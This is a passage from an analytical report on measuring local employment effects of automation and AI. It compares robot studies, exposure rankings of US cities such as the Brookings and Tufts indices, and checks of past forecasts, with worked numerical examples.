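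The profits may leave the city too, if the owners live elsewhere. Clerks who lose their jobs spend less at local businesses, and some of them move away or stop looking for work. The standard exposure formula leaves out all of these effects.

### How employment can fall without a rise in unemployment

Suppose a city loses 2,000 of its 95,000 jobs. Of the people who held them, 1,000 move away, 900 stop looking for work and 100 keep searching. Because there are fewer vacancies, 200 people who were already unemployed also move away or stop looking.

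| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 95,000 | 93,000 |
| Unemployed and looking | 5,000 | 4,900 |
| Labour force (both groups) | 100,000 | 97,900 |
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Employment has fallen by 2.1%, but the unemployment rate has not changed, because it excludes people who have moved away or stopped looking for work. The *employment-to-population ratio*, the share of residents who have a job, would fall because of those who stopped looking, but it may not reflect those who left. A researcher therefore also needs the city's population and its number of jobs.

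If 600 of the lost jobs belonged to commuters from a neighbouring city, some of the unemployment will appear there. To limit this problem, researchers often use *commuting zones*, groups of US counties within which most people both live and work. No boundary removes the problem completely, because some people will still live on one side and work on the other. Some residents of Princeton, New Jersey, for example, work in New York and others in Philadelphia, so any line between the two cities separates some people from their jobs.

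### The local multiplier

When an insurer or a car plant cuts staff, local restaurants, hairdressers and builders lose customers and may cut staff too. The *local multiplier* is the number of other local jobs gained or lost for each job gained or lost in an industry that sells outside the city. Such industries bring in money from elsewhere, whereas a new restaurant may mostly take customers from other restaurants.

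The best-known estimate comes from the economist Enrico Moretti. Using data on nine million workers in 320 US metropolitan areas, he reports that each new innovation job in a city creates five more (quoted in Washington Monthly's *Attracting and Retaining the Skilled*, 2013). Some of the five go to professionals such as lawyers, and others to workers such as waiters and carpenters.

Later estimates are much lower. *Local multipliers in United States cities*, a replication of a 2010 paper by Moretti, found discrepancies in his results and proposed a different method. In *Local employment multipliers in U.S. cities*, van Dijk (2017) estimated that each job in industries that sell outside the city creates 1.6 to 1.7 further jobs. High-wage jobs create 2.0 to 2.3, and low-wage jobs have no significant effect. Moretti's figure of five would be expected to be somewhat higher, because innovation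 jobs pay unusually well, but it is more than twice van Dijk's estimate for high-wage jobs.

Bartik and Sotherland (2019) put the multiplier closer to 1.5 than to 2.0, about a quarter below typical estimates. They include the original job in the total, so a multiplier of 1.5 means half an additional job for each original one, less than a third of van Dijk's figure. They also found that changes in demand matter in all industries, including those that sell only locally.

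### Is exposure an upper bound?

Frank and colleagues wrote that their exposure measure provides an upper bound for technological unemployment in cities. The multiplier can be used to test this claim. Suppose a city has 100,000 jobs, of which 10,000 are fully automatable and in industries that sell outside the city. The other jobs have no exposure, so the city's exposure is 10%. If employers automate all 10,000 jobs, total job losses depend on the multiplier.

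| Estimate | Further jobs lost per job | Total jobs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Bartik and Sotherland | 0.5 | 15,000 |
| van Dijk, all jobs | 1.6–1.7 | 26,000–27,000 |
| van Dijk, high-wage jobs | 2.0–2.3 | 30,000–33,000 |
| Moretti, innovation jobs | 5 | 60,000 |

All of these totals exceed the supposed maximum of 10,000. Unemployment could still stay below 10,000 if enough people moved away or stopped looking for work. If three-quarters of the 15,000 people in the top row did so, only 3,750 would be unemployed. But the exposure formula doesn't guarantee this, and if more than 10,000 of them kept looking, unemployment would exceed the maximum.

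The multipliers may overstate what happens after a sudden loss. Restaurants and shops may keep their staff for a while, and unemployment benefits replace part of the lost spending. The bottom row is especially hard to believe, since it implies that losing a tenth of a city's jobs would destroy well over half of them.

In practice, job losses would be unlikely to exceed Frank and colleagues' upper bound, mainly because they put exposure so high, at half to three-quarters of all employment. They also gave high scores to many local service jobs, such as cashiers, so some of the further losses would be in jobs they had already counted.

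### Industrial robots in US commuting zones

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, measured what happened to employment in places where industries adopted robots. They started from a weighted average much like the standard exposure formula:

exposure to robots = Σ (industry's share of local employment × robots added per thousand workers in that industry).

"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" calculates exposure to industrial robots for 722 commuting zones, using robot counts for 19 industries and local employment shares from 1970. It then compares each zone's exposure with its changes in employment and wages between 1990 and 2007.

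American companies may buy robots for reasons that themselves affect jobs, such as a local recession or a dispute with a union. To separate the effect of robots from the effects of those other causes, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each industry's robot adoption from its robot use in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. A recession in Detroit should have little effect on how many robots Swedish carmakers install.

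One more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. About six fewer people were employed for each additional robot. Exposure differed by about one robot per thousand workers between Pittsburgh and Omaha, and by about nine between Detroit and West Palm Beach.

Many of the lost jobs were not ones a robot could do. Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the effect directly from European robot adoption, without converting it to American robots, and found a fall of 0.45 points. Manufacturing accounted for only 0.16 points of this. The rest came from work that depends on local customers, such as construction, retail and personal services. Men lost jobs mainly in manufacturing, while women lost more outside it. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume, based on engineering studies, that a robot does the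 work of about three people, so a loss of six jobs per robot is twice what the robot could take over directly. If these estimates are right, exposure was not an upper bound on job losses.

But the local losses look surprisingly large. For each manufacturing job lost, about 1.8 other jobs disappeared (0.29/0.16), slightly more than van Dijk's multiplier and more than three times Bartik and Sotherland's. If only half another job had disappeared for each manufacturing job lost, the total fall would have been 0.24 points instead of 0.45. Wages also fell, which would have reduced local spending further, so robots may still explain the whole difference. Something else may also have been hurting the same places.

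The car industry's share of local employment explains 67% of the variation in exposure to robots, so other problems in car-making areas could look like effects of robots. To address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects separately and found a fall of 0.46 points for robots in carmaking and 0.37 points for robots in other industries. Leaving out the ten or so most exposed zones, including Detroit, made the estimated loss larger. These results are good evidence that carmaking alone did not produce the overall effect, although the separate wage estimates for other industries are imprecise in some versions.

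Acemoglu and Restrepo also checked whether places with many robots were already declining before the robots arrived. They found no relationship between a zone's later exposure to robots and its employment or wages between 1970 and 1990. Zones with similar industries suffer similar shocks, so the 722 zones provide less independent evidence than 722 unrelated zones would. Acemoglu and Restrepo recalculated the margins of error to allow for this and found no systematic difference.

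The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimated fall in the employment ratio is 0.59 points for 2000–2007 but 0.25 points for 1990–2014. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that employment may have partly recovered as wages continued to fall. The estimated employment effect is also about 30% smaller if the comparison does not adjust for each zone's share of light manufacturing, which includes textiles and paper. Those industries lost many jobs while adopting few robots, so without that adjustment, places with few robots look worse.

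### Industrial robots in German regions

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the same method to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014 and found no overall loss of jobs, even though Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States. The study used social security records, which cover nearly all private employees and show where each person worked from year to year.

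Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues estimated that each robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs in a region but added about two jobs in services and other non-manufacturing industries, for a net gain of 0.3. An earlier version of the study, *German Robots*, had put the manufacturing loss at two jobs per robot.

Dauth and colleagues also calculated wider margins of error, to allow for regions with similar industries facing similar shocks. With those margins, neither the manufacturing loss nor the service gain is clearly different from zero, and the net effect could be anything from a loss of about two jobs per robot to a gain of about two and a half. That range still excludes the American estimate of six jobs lost per robot.

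Most of the gain came from services that companies buy from other companies, such as IT, cleaning and security. Hotels, restaurants and hairdressers gained very little. One possible explanation is that factories with robots produce more and so need more outside services. But some of the new jobs may be old ones under a different employer. If a carmaker dismisses its cleaners and hires a cleaning firm, manufacturing loses jobs and services gain them, even though the work is the same. Dauth and colleagues acknowledge that automation may be related to this kind of outsourcing.

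Dauth and colleagues repeated the analysis without eastern Germany and with regions combined into larger areas, and found the same pattern each time. The car industry is a bigger concern in the German study than in the American one, because the gain in service jobs came from robots in carmaking, while the loss of manufacturing jobs was similar for robots in carmaking and in other industries. Germany exports many cars, and Dauth and colleagues suggest that the large foreign market increased the productivity gains. A region whose factories export less might lose manufacturing jobs without gaining service jobs.

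Existing factory workers in regions with more robots were more likely to stay at their original plant. About three-quarters of this effect came from people who changed occupation within the plant, often to a better-paid one. Those who had to leave their plant typically earned less afterwards. A little over half of the manufacturing job losses fell on people who had not yet started work in 1994 and never got a factory job. Many of them worked in services instead, and young people in these regions became more likely to go to university.

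Strong unions may explain part of this. The manufacturing loss was about three times as large in regions with below-average union membership, though both estimates are imprecise and the regions may differ in other ways. If German employers found it harder to dismiss workers, they had more reason to retrain them, and fewer families would have suddenly cut their spending. An American city with the same number of robots could therefore do much worse.

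### Migration and withdrawal from the labour force

In one version of their estimates, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that an additional robot per thousand workers reduced a zone's employment by 2%. Of this, 0.5 points came from a smaller population and 1.5 from a lower employment rate among those who stayed. They estimated that about three-quarters of the additional people without work left the labour force and a quarter were unemployed.

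These estimates imply that for every 100 fewer people employed, the decline in population accounts for about 25, people leaving the labour force for 56 and unemployment for only 19. This split is rough because the migration estimates are imprecise and vary between versions of the analysis. But people in exposed zones also claimed more retirement and disability benefits, which supports the finding that many had stopped looking for work.

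Population can fall even if the displaced workers stay, because fewer people may move in, or other residents may move out because the area has less to attract them. House prices and rents also fell in the exposed zones, which makes it cheaper to stay and harder for homeowners to sell and buy somewhere more expensive.

In Germany, migration had almost no part in the loss of manufacturing jobs but mattered much more for the growth in service jobs. People who had worked in a different region in 1994 accounted for about 29% of the increase in service employment, according to Dauth and colleagues. A region can therefore replace its lost factory jobs even if some of the people who would have held them don't get the new jobs.

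### Telephone operators in American cities

Researchers who study robots have to infer from industry data how many each place received. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, had a more precise record, the dates when American cities switched from human telephone operators to mechanical exchanges. Operators had connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, but dial telephones let callers make local connections themselves.

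Feigenbaum and Gross found the dates in the archives of AT&T, the main telephone company, and in thousands of local newspaper articles. They focused on 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 switched by 1940. Cities of this size usually switched all their telephones at once. Feigenbaum and Gross used complete census records from 1910 to 1940 to compare young women in cities that had switched with those in similar-sized cities that had not.

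After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. The job had provided about 2% of employment for this group, but that share understates its importance. Up to 40% of operators left each year and new recruits replaced them, so perhaps 10% to 15% of women born around 1900 would have held the job at some point.

Yet later groups of young women were just as likely to have jobs as those before the switch. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not previously employed any, and others took lower-paid work in restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages had fallen substantially, though wage records from the period are limited. The telephone company's savings cannot explain the new jobs, because mechanical switching did little to raise productivity. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new work for young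 women, who had become easier to hire.

Existing operators did worse, and ten years later they were less likely to be working than similar women. Those who did have jobs were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Older operators in particular tended to leave the workforce. A city's employment rate can recover because new entrants find other work, even if the people who lost their jobs never recover.

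To follow the operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to trace women who changed their names when they married. They used family trees built by users of a genealogy website, and compared each operator with working women from the same neighbourhood who were similar in age, race, marital status and whether they had children. They could follow only about one operator in six. Women whose descendants research family history are probably easier to find, so the sample may be unusual. Feigenbaum and Gross reweighted the sample to make it more representative, and they traced the comparison group in the same way, which should remove some of the bias.

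AT&T did not choose the cities at random. In a separate study, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that mechanical switching was profitable only in larger markets, so it spread as the technology improved or markets grew. Young women in a growing city might have found work anyway. But employment, marriage and school attendance had followed similar trends in cities of similar size before some of them switched. That makes the comparison fairly convincing, though AT&T could still have anticipated growth that came later.

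The recovery may also have been slow. The census took place only every ten years, so a city that switched in 1921 could have had several bad years before 1930 that the data would not show. Lost jobs were harder to replace in cities that relied on manufacturing and during the Great Depression.

Feigenbaum and Gross accept that automating telephone switching affected a smaller share of the workforce than robots or AI might. They reply that it replaced operators more abruptly than workers in most occupations now at risk are likely to be replaced, and that cities still adjusted. But office work was expanding rapidly at the time and employed many young women with similar skills. If a technology reduced demand for operators, typists and secretaries all at once, the next generation would have fewer jobs to choose from.

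### From local effects to a national total

All three studies compare places, which shows how much better or worse one place did than another but not the effects they share. Suppose city A loses 3,000 jobs to robots and lower local spending, while city B has no robots. The robots also make goods cheaper, and the money people save supports 1,000 extra jobs in each city. City A has then lost 2,000 jobs overall, but comparing it with city B shows a loss of 3,000.

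| | City A | City B | Both cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and lower local spending | −3,000 | 0 | −3,000 |
| Cheaper goods | +1,000 | +1,000 | +2,000 |
| Net change | −2,000 | +1,000 | −1,000 |

City A did worse than city B by 3,000 jobs. A researcher who assumed that the robots had no effect on B would conclude that they had caused a total loss of 3,000 jobs, three times the true number. If the shared effect were instead a loss of 1,000 jobs in each city, the difference would still be 3,000 but the total loss would be 5,000, so the researcher would underestimate it.

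Migration also distorts the comparison. If 500 workers leave jobs in A for new jobs in B, the gap between the cities grows by 1,000 jobs while the total stays the same. Local multipliers have a similar problem, because a growing city may draw some of its new workers and businesses from other cities.

The United States added about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's local estimate of six jobs lost per robot implies a loss of 756,000 jobs. Their national estimate is lower, at about 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot, because cheaper goods and higher profits benefit people in other places. A 2017 version of the study put the fall in the employment ratio at 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. The published national figure of 0.2 is near the bottom of that range.

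The local estimate comes from comparing places, but the national estimate also depends on a model of how those places trade with each other. One of the model's assumptions is that robots cut costs by about 30% in the tasks they take over. Acemoglu and Restrepo got similar answers with other values, but they advise more caution about the national estimate than the local one. Dauth and colleagues also warn that regional comparisons are poorly suited to measuring national effects, so their finding of no net job loss in exposed German regions does not show that Germany as a whole lost no jobs.

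Dividing a national total among cities also causes errors. In the example, A loses 2,000 jobs and B gains 1,000, a combined loss of 1,000. Dividing that loss in proportion to population would assign 500 lost jobs to each city if they were the same size, and dividing it in proportion to exposure would assign all 1,000 to A. Each city's loss or gain depends on where the cheaper goods create work, which cannot be worked out from the national total, so a better formula for dividing it would not help.

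## Why current estimates for the same cities disagree

In January 2019, three researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, ranked the 100 largest US metropolitan areas by the share of their work that machines could take over. San Jose, in Silicon Valley, came 99th. That November, the same researchers published another ranking, and San Jose came first. They had used different occupation scores for the second ranking, and the city had hardly changed in between.

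### Two rankings in one year

*Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (Muro, Maxim and Whiton, 2019) produced the January ranking by combining local job counts with scores from the consultancy McKinsey. Each score was the share of an occupation's tasks that existing technology could automate, counting robots, software and AI together. Like Frank and colleagues a year earlier, Muro and colleagues found more exposure in smaller places. In metropolitan areas with fewer than 250,000 people, machines could do 48% of the average job's tasks, compared with 40.4% in San Jose and 42.2% in New York. They called their figures an upper bound, "perhaps even an extreme one", and said McKinsey expected full adoption no earlier than 2065.

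The November ranking, in *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim 2019), used scores for AI alone. Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford, had created them by extracting pairs of words such as "diagnose disease" from 16,400 AI patents and looking for similar pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. An occupation scored high if many patents described tasks like those its workers do.

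| | Rank, January 2019 | Rank, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Toledo | 1 | 32 |
| Las Vegas | 5 | 98 |
| Bakersfield | 20 | 2 |
| Detroit | 57 | 6 |
| New York | 98 | 81 |
| San Jose | 99 | 1 |
| Washington, DC | 100 | 18 |

Las Vegas fell because of its hotels and restaurants. Accommodation and food services had the highest automation potential of 20 industry groups in January and the lowest AI exposure in November. Bakersfield rose partly because Webb's scores are highest for farm work.

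Both rankings could be right, since they cover different machines. A restaurant can replace cashiers with ordering kiosks without using anything in the patents Webb analyzed. But a city could not calculate its total exposure by adding the two figures, because the January figures are percentages of tasks and the November figures are distances from the national average.

Patents were also an imperfect guide to what AI would do next. In Webb's scores, office and administrative support has below-average exposure to AI, and web developers are almost exactly average. Both kinds of work score high on measures of exposure to generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code.

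### Scores for generative AI

Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts will likely differ* (2025) used ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023 with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. By these ratings, generative AI could change at least half the tasks of 43% of workers in San Jose and 31% in Las Vegas. The average was 35% in metropolitan areas and 30% elsewhere. Brookings concluded that the geography of AI exposure would be "exactly opposite" to that of earlier automation.

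It is unclear what the 43% measures. Brookings describes it as a share of workers, but according to its note on methods, it is an average of exposure ratings. By that method, a city where AI could affect 43% of every worker's tasks would also score 43%, even though no worker there could have half their tasks affected. The comparison between San Jose and Las Vegas is sound either way, because Brookings used the same method for both.

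### The two invented cities with new scores

New scores can reverse the ranking of the two cities in the invented example from the start. Office professionals still hold 40% of the jobs in the large city and 20% in the small one, but their score is now 0.6, while manual and service workers score 0.3.

| | Old scores | New scores |
|---|---|---|
| Office professionals | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Manual and service workers | 0.8 | 0.3 |
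| **Large city** | **0.56** | **0.42** |
| **Small city** | **0.68** | **0.36** |

The large city now has the higher estimate, although nobody in either city has changed jobs. With only two groups, the gap between the cities is

E(large) − E(small) = 0.2 × (professionals' score − other workers' score),

where 0.2 is the difference in the professionals' share of jobs. The order of the cities therefore depends only on which group has the higher score.

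In 2018, Frank and colleagues tested the effect of random errors in the scores and wrote that only errors of over 50% would remove the link between city size and exposure. Suppose each group in the example consists of 100 equally large occupations, and each score is wrong by a random amount of up to 0.5 in either direction. These errors have a standard deviation of 0.29, but averaging over a group reduces it to 0.029. To reverse the ranking, the two averages would have to move 0.6 closer together. That is about 15 times the standard deviation of the difference between them, so it will practically never happen by chance.

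However, an increase of just over 0.3 is enough if all professionals' scores rise together and everyone else's fall by the same amount. The new scores differ from the old ones by 0.4 and 0.5, no more than the largest errors in the 2018 test. The claim is therefore correct for independent errors but wrong for shared ones. The arithmetic is the same whether the old scores were mistaken or the technology changed.

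Frank and colleagues had recommended the comparison between cities to sceptical readers, but it held up less well than the rest of their results. Officials who used the 2018 ranking to decide whether to worry about their city's office workers would have been badly misled within a few years.

### How the Tufts index is calculated

The estimates so far measure exposure. In March 2026, Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University's Fletcher School, published an index that estimates job losses instead. Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* projects that AI could displace 9.3 million of 151 million US jobs within two to five years, with a range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million. *AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk Methodology* describes the method.

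Digital Planet starts with records of what people used two AI assistants for, Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 and Anthropic's Claude in 2025. It sorts the conversations by work activity, keeps an estimate of how much the AI was automating the work, and adjusts for how common each activity is in the economy.

Chatbot records are evidence of what people do with AI, but they cover only two products. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) point out in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that lawyers, for example, may rely on specialised services that these records miss.

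**Present automation.** The usage figures don't directly measure how much of an activity AI does, so Digital Planet assumes that AI already does 25% of the most heavily automated activity and scales the others in proportion. An activity with one twenty-fifth as much use therefore starts at 1%.

**Future automation.** Digital Planet then moves every task the same distance along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. The distance is 5 units in the main scenario. If p is the share of a task that AI does now and q is the share it will do later, then

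q/(1 − q) = e⁵ × p/(1 − p),

where e⁵ is about 148. The table shows how much depends on the number 5.

| Distance along the curve | A task now at 1% | A task now at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 69% |
| 5 (main scenario) | 60% | 94% |
| 7 | 92% | 99% |

The result also depends on how much of the most automated activity AI is assumed to do today. If that share were 10% instead of 25%, the task that was at 1% would start at 0.4% and reach only 37%. An activity with no recorded use would stay at zero however far it moved along the curve.

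Digital Planet's methodology includes no way to convert units on the curve into years. The main report still gives a period of two to five years, so the timing is a judgement that the calculation does not support.

To estimate how automating tasks affects employment, Digital Planet removes the automated share of each task and calculates how this changes the amount of work in the occupation and the average expertise the work requires. It then estimates the change in employment using the relationships Autor and Thompson found between such changes and employment.

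Digital Planet weights tasks by how often people do them, not by how long they take. Suppose an analyst answers a two-minute email every hour and writes 24 reports a year, each taking a day. The emails take about 70 hours a year and the reports 192, but the emails get 99% of the weight.

Autor and Thompson estimated the relationships from about four decades of data, during which occupations both gained and lost tasks. Digital Planet applies these relationships to a few years in which occupations only lose tasks, sometimes most of their tasks. It also chose a version of the estimates that leaves out four outliers. These are presumably occupations that collapsed, such as telephone operators, which matter most to an estimate of job losses.

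Some physical tasks fall under the same activity as desk work. For example, a bailiff who announces the judge and a copy editor who writes headlines both provide information to the public. Digital Planet therefore cuts the predicted losses for physical occupations by a third, by two-thirds or completely. A small difference near the boundary between the first two cuts can double an occupation's predicted loss, from a third of the original figure to two-thirds.

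The methodology also seems to contain a scaling error. It subtracts 1 from a rating between 1 and 5, then divides by 5 to get a score from 0 to 1, but it would have to divide by 4 for the score to reach 1. As described, an occupation rated 4.5 for physical work keeps a third of its predicted loss, when it would keep none with the correct divisor.

Finally, Digital Planet estimates local job losses by multiplying each occupation's national loss rate by the number of people who did that job in each area in May 2024. The predicted loss for computer programmers is 55% in both San Jose and Toledo. This is the standard exposure formula with different scores, so it leaves out local employers, local spending and migration.

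### What the Tufts figures leave out

Digital Planet excludes new jobs because it considers the evidence about them still weak, so the "Net Job Loss" column in its tables does not subtract any jobs gained. But the figures use Autor and Thompson's relationships, which come from actual employment data and so already include some of the extra demand that helped occupations in the past. The figures therefore fall somewhere between displacement and net employment change, and it is hard to say where.

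For New York, Digital Planet projects a loss of more than 600,000 jobs out of about 9 million. If the city's losses varied in proportion to the national range, they would run from

600,000 × 2.7/9.3 ≈ 175,000 to 600,000 × 19.5/9.3 ≈ 1.26 million.

This range is only an illustration. In a faster scenario, losses would not grow by the same proportion everywhere. Digital Planet identifies 33 occupations, with 4.9 million workers, whose predicted losses swing from below 10% to above 40% depending on the scenario. A city with many of these workers would have a wider range of predicted losses than the country as a whole.

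Even the sevenfold national range understates the uncertainty, because it covers slower and faster adoption but not possible errors in the other steps, such as the link between tasks and employment or the treatment of physical work.

Digital Planet defends the index as "scenario-based rather than deterministic", a view of plausible futures and not a forecast. It says the index is meant to let governments, businesses and workers prepare before the losses arrive. It also lists many reasons events could turn out differently, including licensing rules, union bargaining and the time companies need to reorganise.

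This is a good defence of making such a calculation. A city that waits for proof of job losses before planning retraining will start too late. Even planners who distrust the total can use the finding that 26 occupations account for half of the projected losses. But a scenario is useful only if readers know its assumptions, and few people who hear that New York could lose 600,000 jobs will know about the 25% and 5-unit assumptions. The report also states that each additional percentage point of automation "will" reduce employment by 0.75 points, and the Fletcher School announced the index as a measure of "actual vulnerability to job loss".

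Fortune (2026) added an error when it reported that the 9.3 million jobs amounted to $200 billion in lost income. The index gives $757 billion for 9.3 million jobs and $200 billion for its slowest scenario. Bhaskar Chakravorti, who led the study, told Fortune that 14 "knowledge-driven" metropolitan areas faced 3.6 times the job loss of more traditional manufacturing ones.

### Job postings instead of jobs

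Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search website, published scores for 386 US metropolitan areas in 2026. Its researchers rated almost 2,900 skills by how much generative AI could change the way people perform them. An area's score is roughly the percentage of skills in a typical local job posting that AI could substantially change, so it does not measure job losses. San Jose scores highest at 59, followed by Seattle at 57 and Washington at 54. The average is 44, and the lowest scores are about 40.

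Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, and Gadsden, Alabama, are among the five lowest. In January 2019, Muro and colleagues had placed both among the ten most exposed metropolitan areas of any size.

Indeed Hiring Lab weights its scores by the jobs that employers advertised in the 12 months to May 2026, not by the jobs people held. Suppose software work has a score of 70 and all other work has a score of 40. In a city where software accounts for 20% of both jobs and postings, the average is 46. If software companies there cut back on hiring and software falls to 10% of postings, the score drops to 43, even if the city has just as many programmers. If AI caused the fall in hiring, it would make the city look less exposed to AI. Three points is a large difference when most areas score between 40 and 50.

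Job postings have the advantage of being recent and showing where new workers are likely to find jobs. They also give more weight to jobs with high turnover, since employers have to advertise these more often.

### Which workers could find other jobs

San Jose comes first on several measures, but its workers may also be among the best placed to cope. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, rated occupations by four things that affect how workers fare after losing a job: their savings, their age, how easily their skills transfer to growing occupations, and the population density of the places where they work.

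Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million had jobs with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million were in the lowest quarter for capacity to adapt. Most of that group did clerical and administrative work, and about 86% were women.

This second group makes up between 2.4% and 6.9% of jobs in each metropolitan area. The highest shares are in college towns and state capitals, such as Stillwater, Oklahoma, and Springfield, Illinois. Tech centres such as San Jose and Seattle have the highest concentrations of workers who are both exposed and able to adapt. A government deciding where to send help for displaced workers could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which kind of ranking it uses.

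As Manning and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence behind the measure of capacity comes mainly from local job losses, after which people could look for similar work elsewhere. This is a serious limitation because a programmer's transferable skills would help much less if AI reduced demand for programmers, analysts and technical writers all at once. In that case, San Jose might cope much worse than its score suggests.

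### Differences within Beijing

Exposure to generative AI follows a similar pattern within Beijing. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) used five AI models to score 1,605 occupations for exposure and matched them to about 5 million job postings. Exposure was highest in core districts with a lot of knowledge work, including the technology centre of Zhongguancun, and low in old industrial districts and conservation zones on the outskirts.

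An average for the whole of Beijing would hide these differences, just as an average for metropolitan New York hides those between Manhattan and its outer suburbs. The map also shows where people work, and they may live in different districts. If offices in the core cut staff, some of the lost spending would be in residential areas that the map marks as safe.

### Scores from 2023 and earlier

Many recent estimates still depend on old judgements about what AI can do.

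| Estimate | Source of the scores | Local weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muro and colleagues, January 2019 | McKinsey's 2017 estimates | Jobs |
| Muro and colleagues, November 2019 | AI patents, matched by Webb in 2019 | Jobs |
| Brookings, 2025 | Ratings from 2023 | Jobs |
| Manning and colleagues, 2026 | Ratings from 2023 | Jobs |
| Digital Planet, 2026, job losses | Use of AI assistants in 2024 and 2025 | Jobs |
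| Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026 | Skill ratings from 2025 | Job postings |

Digital Planet publishes a separate exposure score that combines studies from 2018, 2021 and 2023. Researchers still commonly use the 2023 ratings. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, uses the version produced by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, alongside an index from 2021.

Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if an AI language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this by itself, ½ if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. The ½ is a choice about how much credit to give software that nobody has built yet, and Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle that choice.

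Suppose AI alone could speed up 40% of the professionals' work in the two invented cities and 10% of the other workers' work. In each group, another 40% of the work could be sped up only with additional software. Giving that work half credit produces the scores used above, 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for professionals and 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 for other workers.

| Credit for tasks that need more software | Large city | Small city |
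|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| ½ | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The large city's estimate nearly triples from the first row to the last, but the gap between the cities stays at 0.06. The gap is constant only because both groups have the same share of tasks that need more software. If the shares differed, changing the credit for those tasks could also change the cities' ranking.

To update the ratings, Mouchel and colleagues had seven AI models assess nearly 19,000 combinations of occupation and task. They asked about a system that can plan, browse the web and work in a person's ordinary office software, as AI agents now do. When the researchers combined the seven models' ratings in the way that best matched actual use of Claude, they found fewer exposed workers than under the 2023 ratings with a credit of ½, but more with a credit of 0. This would make sense if AI can now directly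 do some tasks that once needed extra software, while stricter questions ruled out others. Matching the ratings to Claude's use also favours the more cautious models, because most tasks show no recorded use.

Even updated ratings would give the same score to an assistant that saves a programmer half a day and an agent that does the whole job alone, because a task gets the full score once AI can halve the time it takes. That difference mattered little in 2023, but agents can now finish long pieces of work without help, and an employer who uses one may hire nobody at all. Old scores therefore probably understate how much computer-based work AI could now take over completely, even for occupations that already had high scores.

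Newer measures agree with the 2023 ratings on the broad pattern. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* scores occupations by how readily AI could learn them, and its scores have a correlation of about 0.92 with the 2023 ratings. The correlation falls to about 0.4 when the comparison leaves out tasks whose physical demands rule out AI. Much of the agreement is therefore about which work is physical. That is enough to rank San Jose above Las Vegas with some confidence, but it is a much weaker basis for ranking San Jose against Washington or New York, because those cities differ mostly in the kinds of office work people do.

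## How past forecasts compare with local employment records

Researchers have checked some exposure estimates from before generative AI against later employment by occupation and by country. Checking estimates for one city is harder because local records are less precise and few city forecasts have reached their end date.

### Occupations named as examples

In a 2022 study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel followed 27 occupations cited as at risk in well-known works on robots and AI, including truck drivers, paralegals and fast-food workers. Between 2008 and 2018 their combined employment grew by 7.5%, slightly faster than total employment (6.6%). The bureau had projected 7.8% for the group, but its projections for individual occupations were less accurate.

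| | Projected change, 2008–2018 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Labourers and freight movers | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| **All the occupations together** | **+7.8%** | **+7.5%** |

The average error for a single occupation was about 15 percentage points, but the errors nearly cancelled out in the total. They may not cancel out in a single city, because each city has its own mix of jobs. A city full of warehouses would have done much better than projected, and one full of telemarketing centres much worse.

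Handel also tested the 47% figure as if it were a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear in 20 years. Employment would have to fall by roughly 25% per decade for that to happen. Between 1999 and 2018, only about 15% of occupations, which held 9% of jobs, shrank that fast. This is strong evidence against the popular reading of the 47%, but Frey and Osborne had not estimated how many jobs would be lost. Writers picked the 27 occupations as examples, and they are not a representative sample of high-scoring jobs. The employment figures also end before generative AI.

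The growth in total employment also hid many losses. Occupations that shrank by more than 5% between 1999 and 2018 lost 8.5 million jobs, while the others gained more than 28 million.

### Risk scores in 21 countries

*What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (OECD, 2021) checked the risk scores behind the OECD's own estimate that 14% of jobs were at high risk. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the other half. The scores were a useful guide to which occupations would grow more slowly, but even the riskier half gained jobs.

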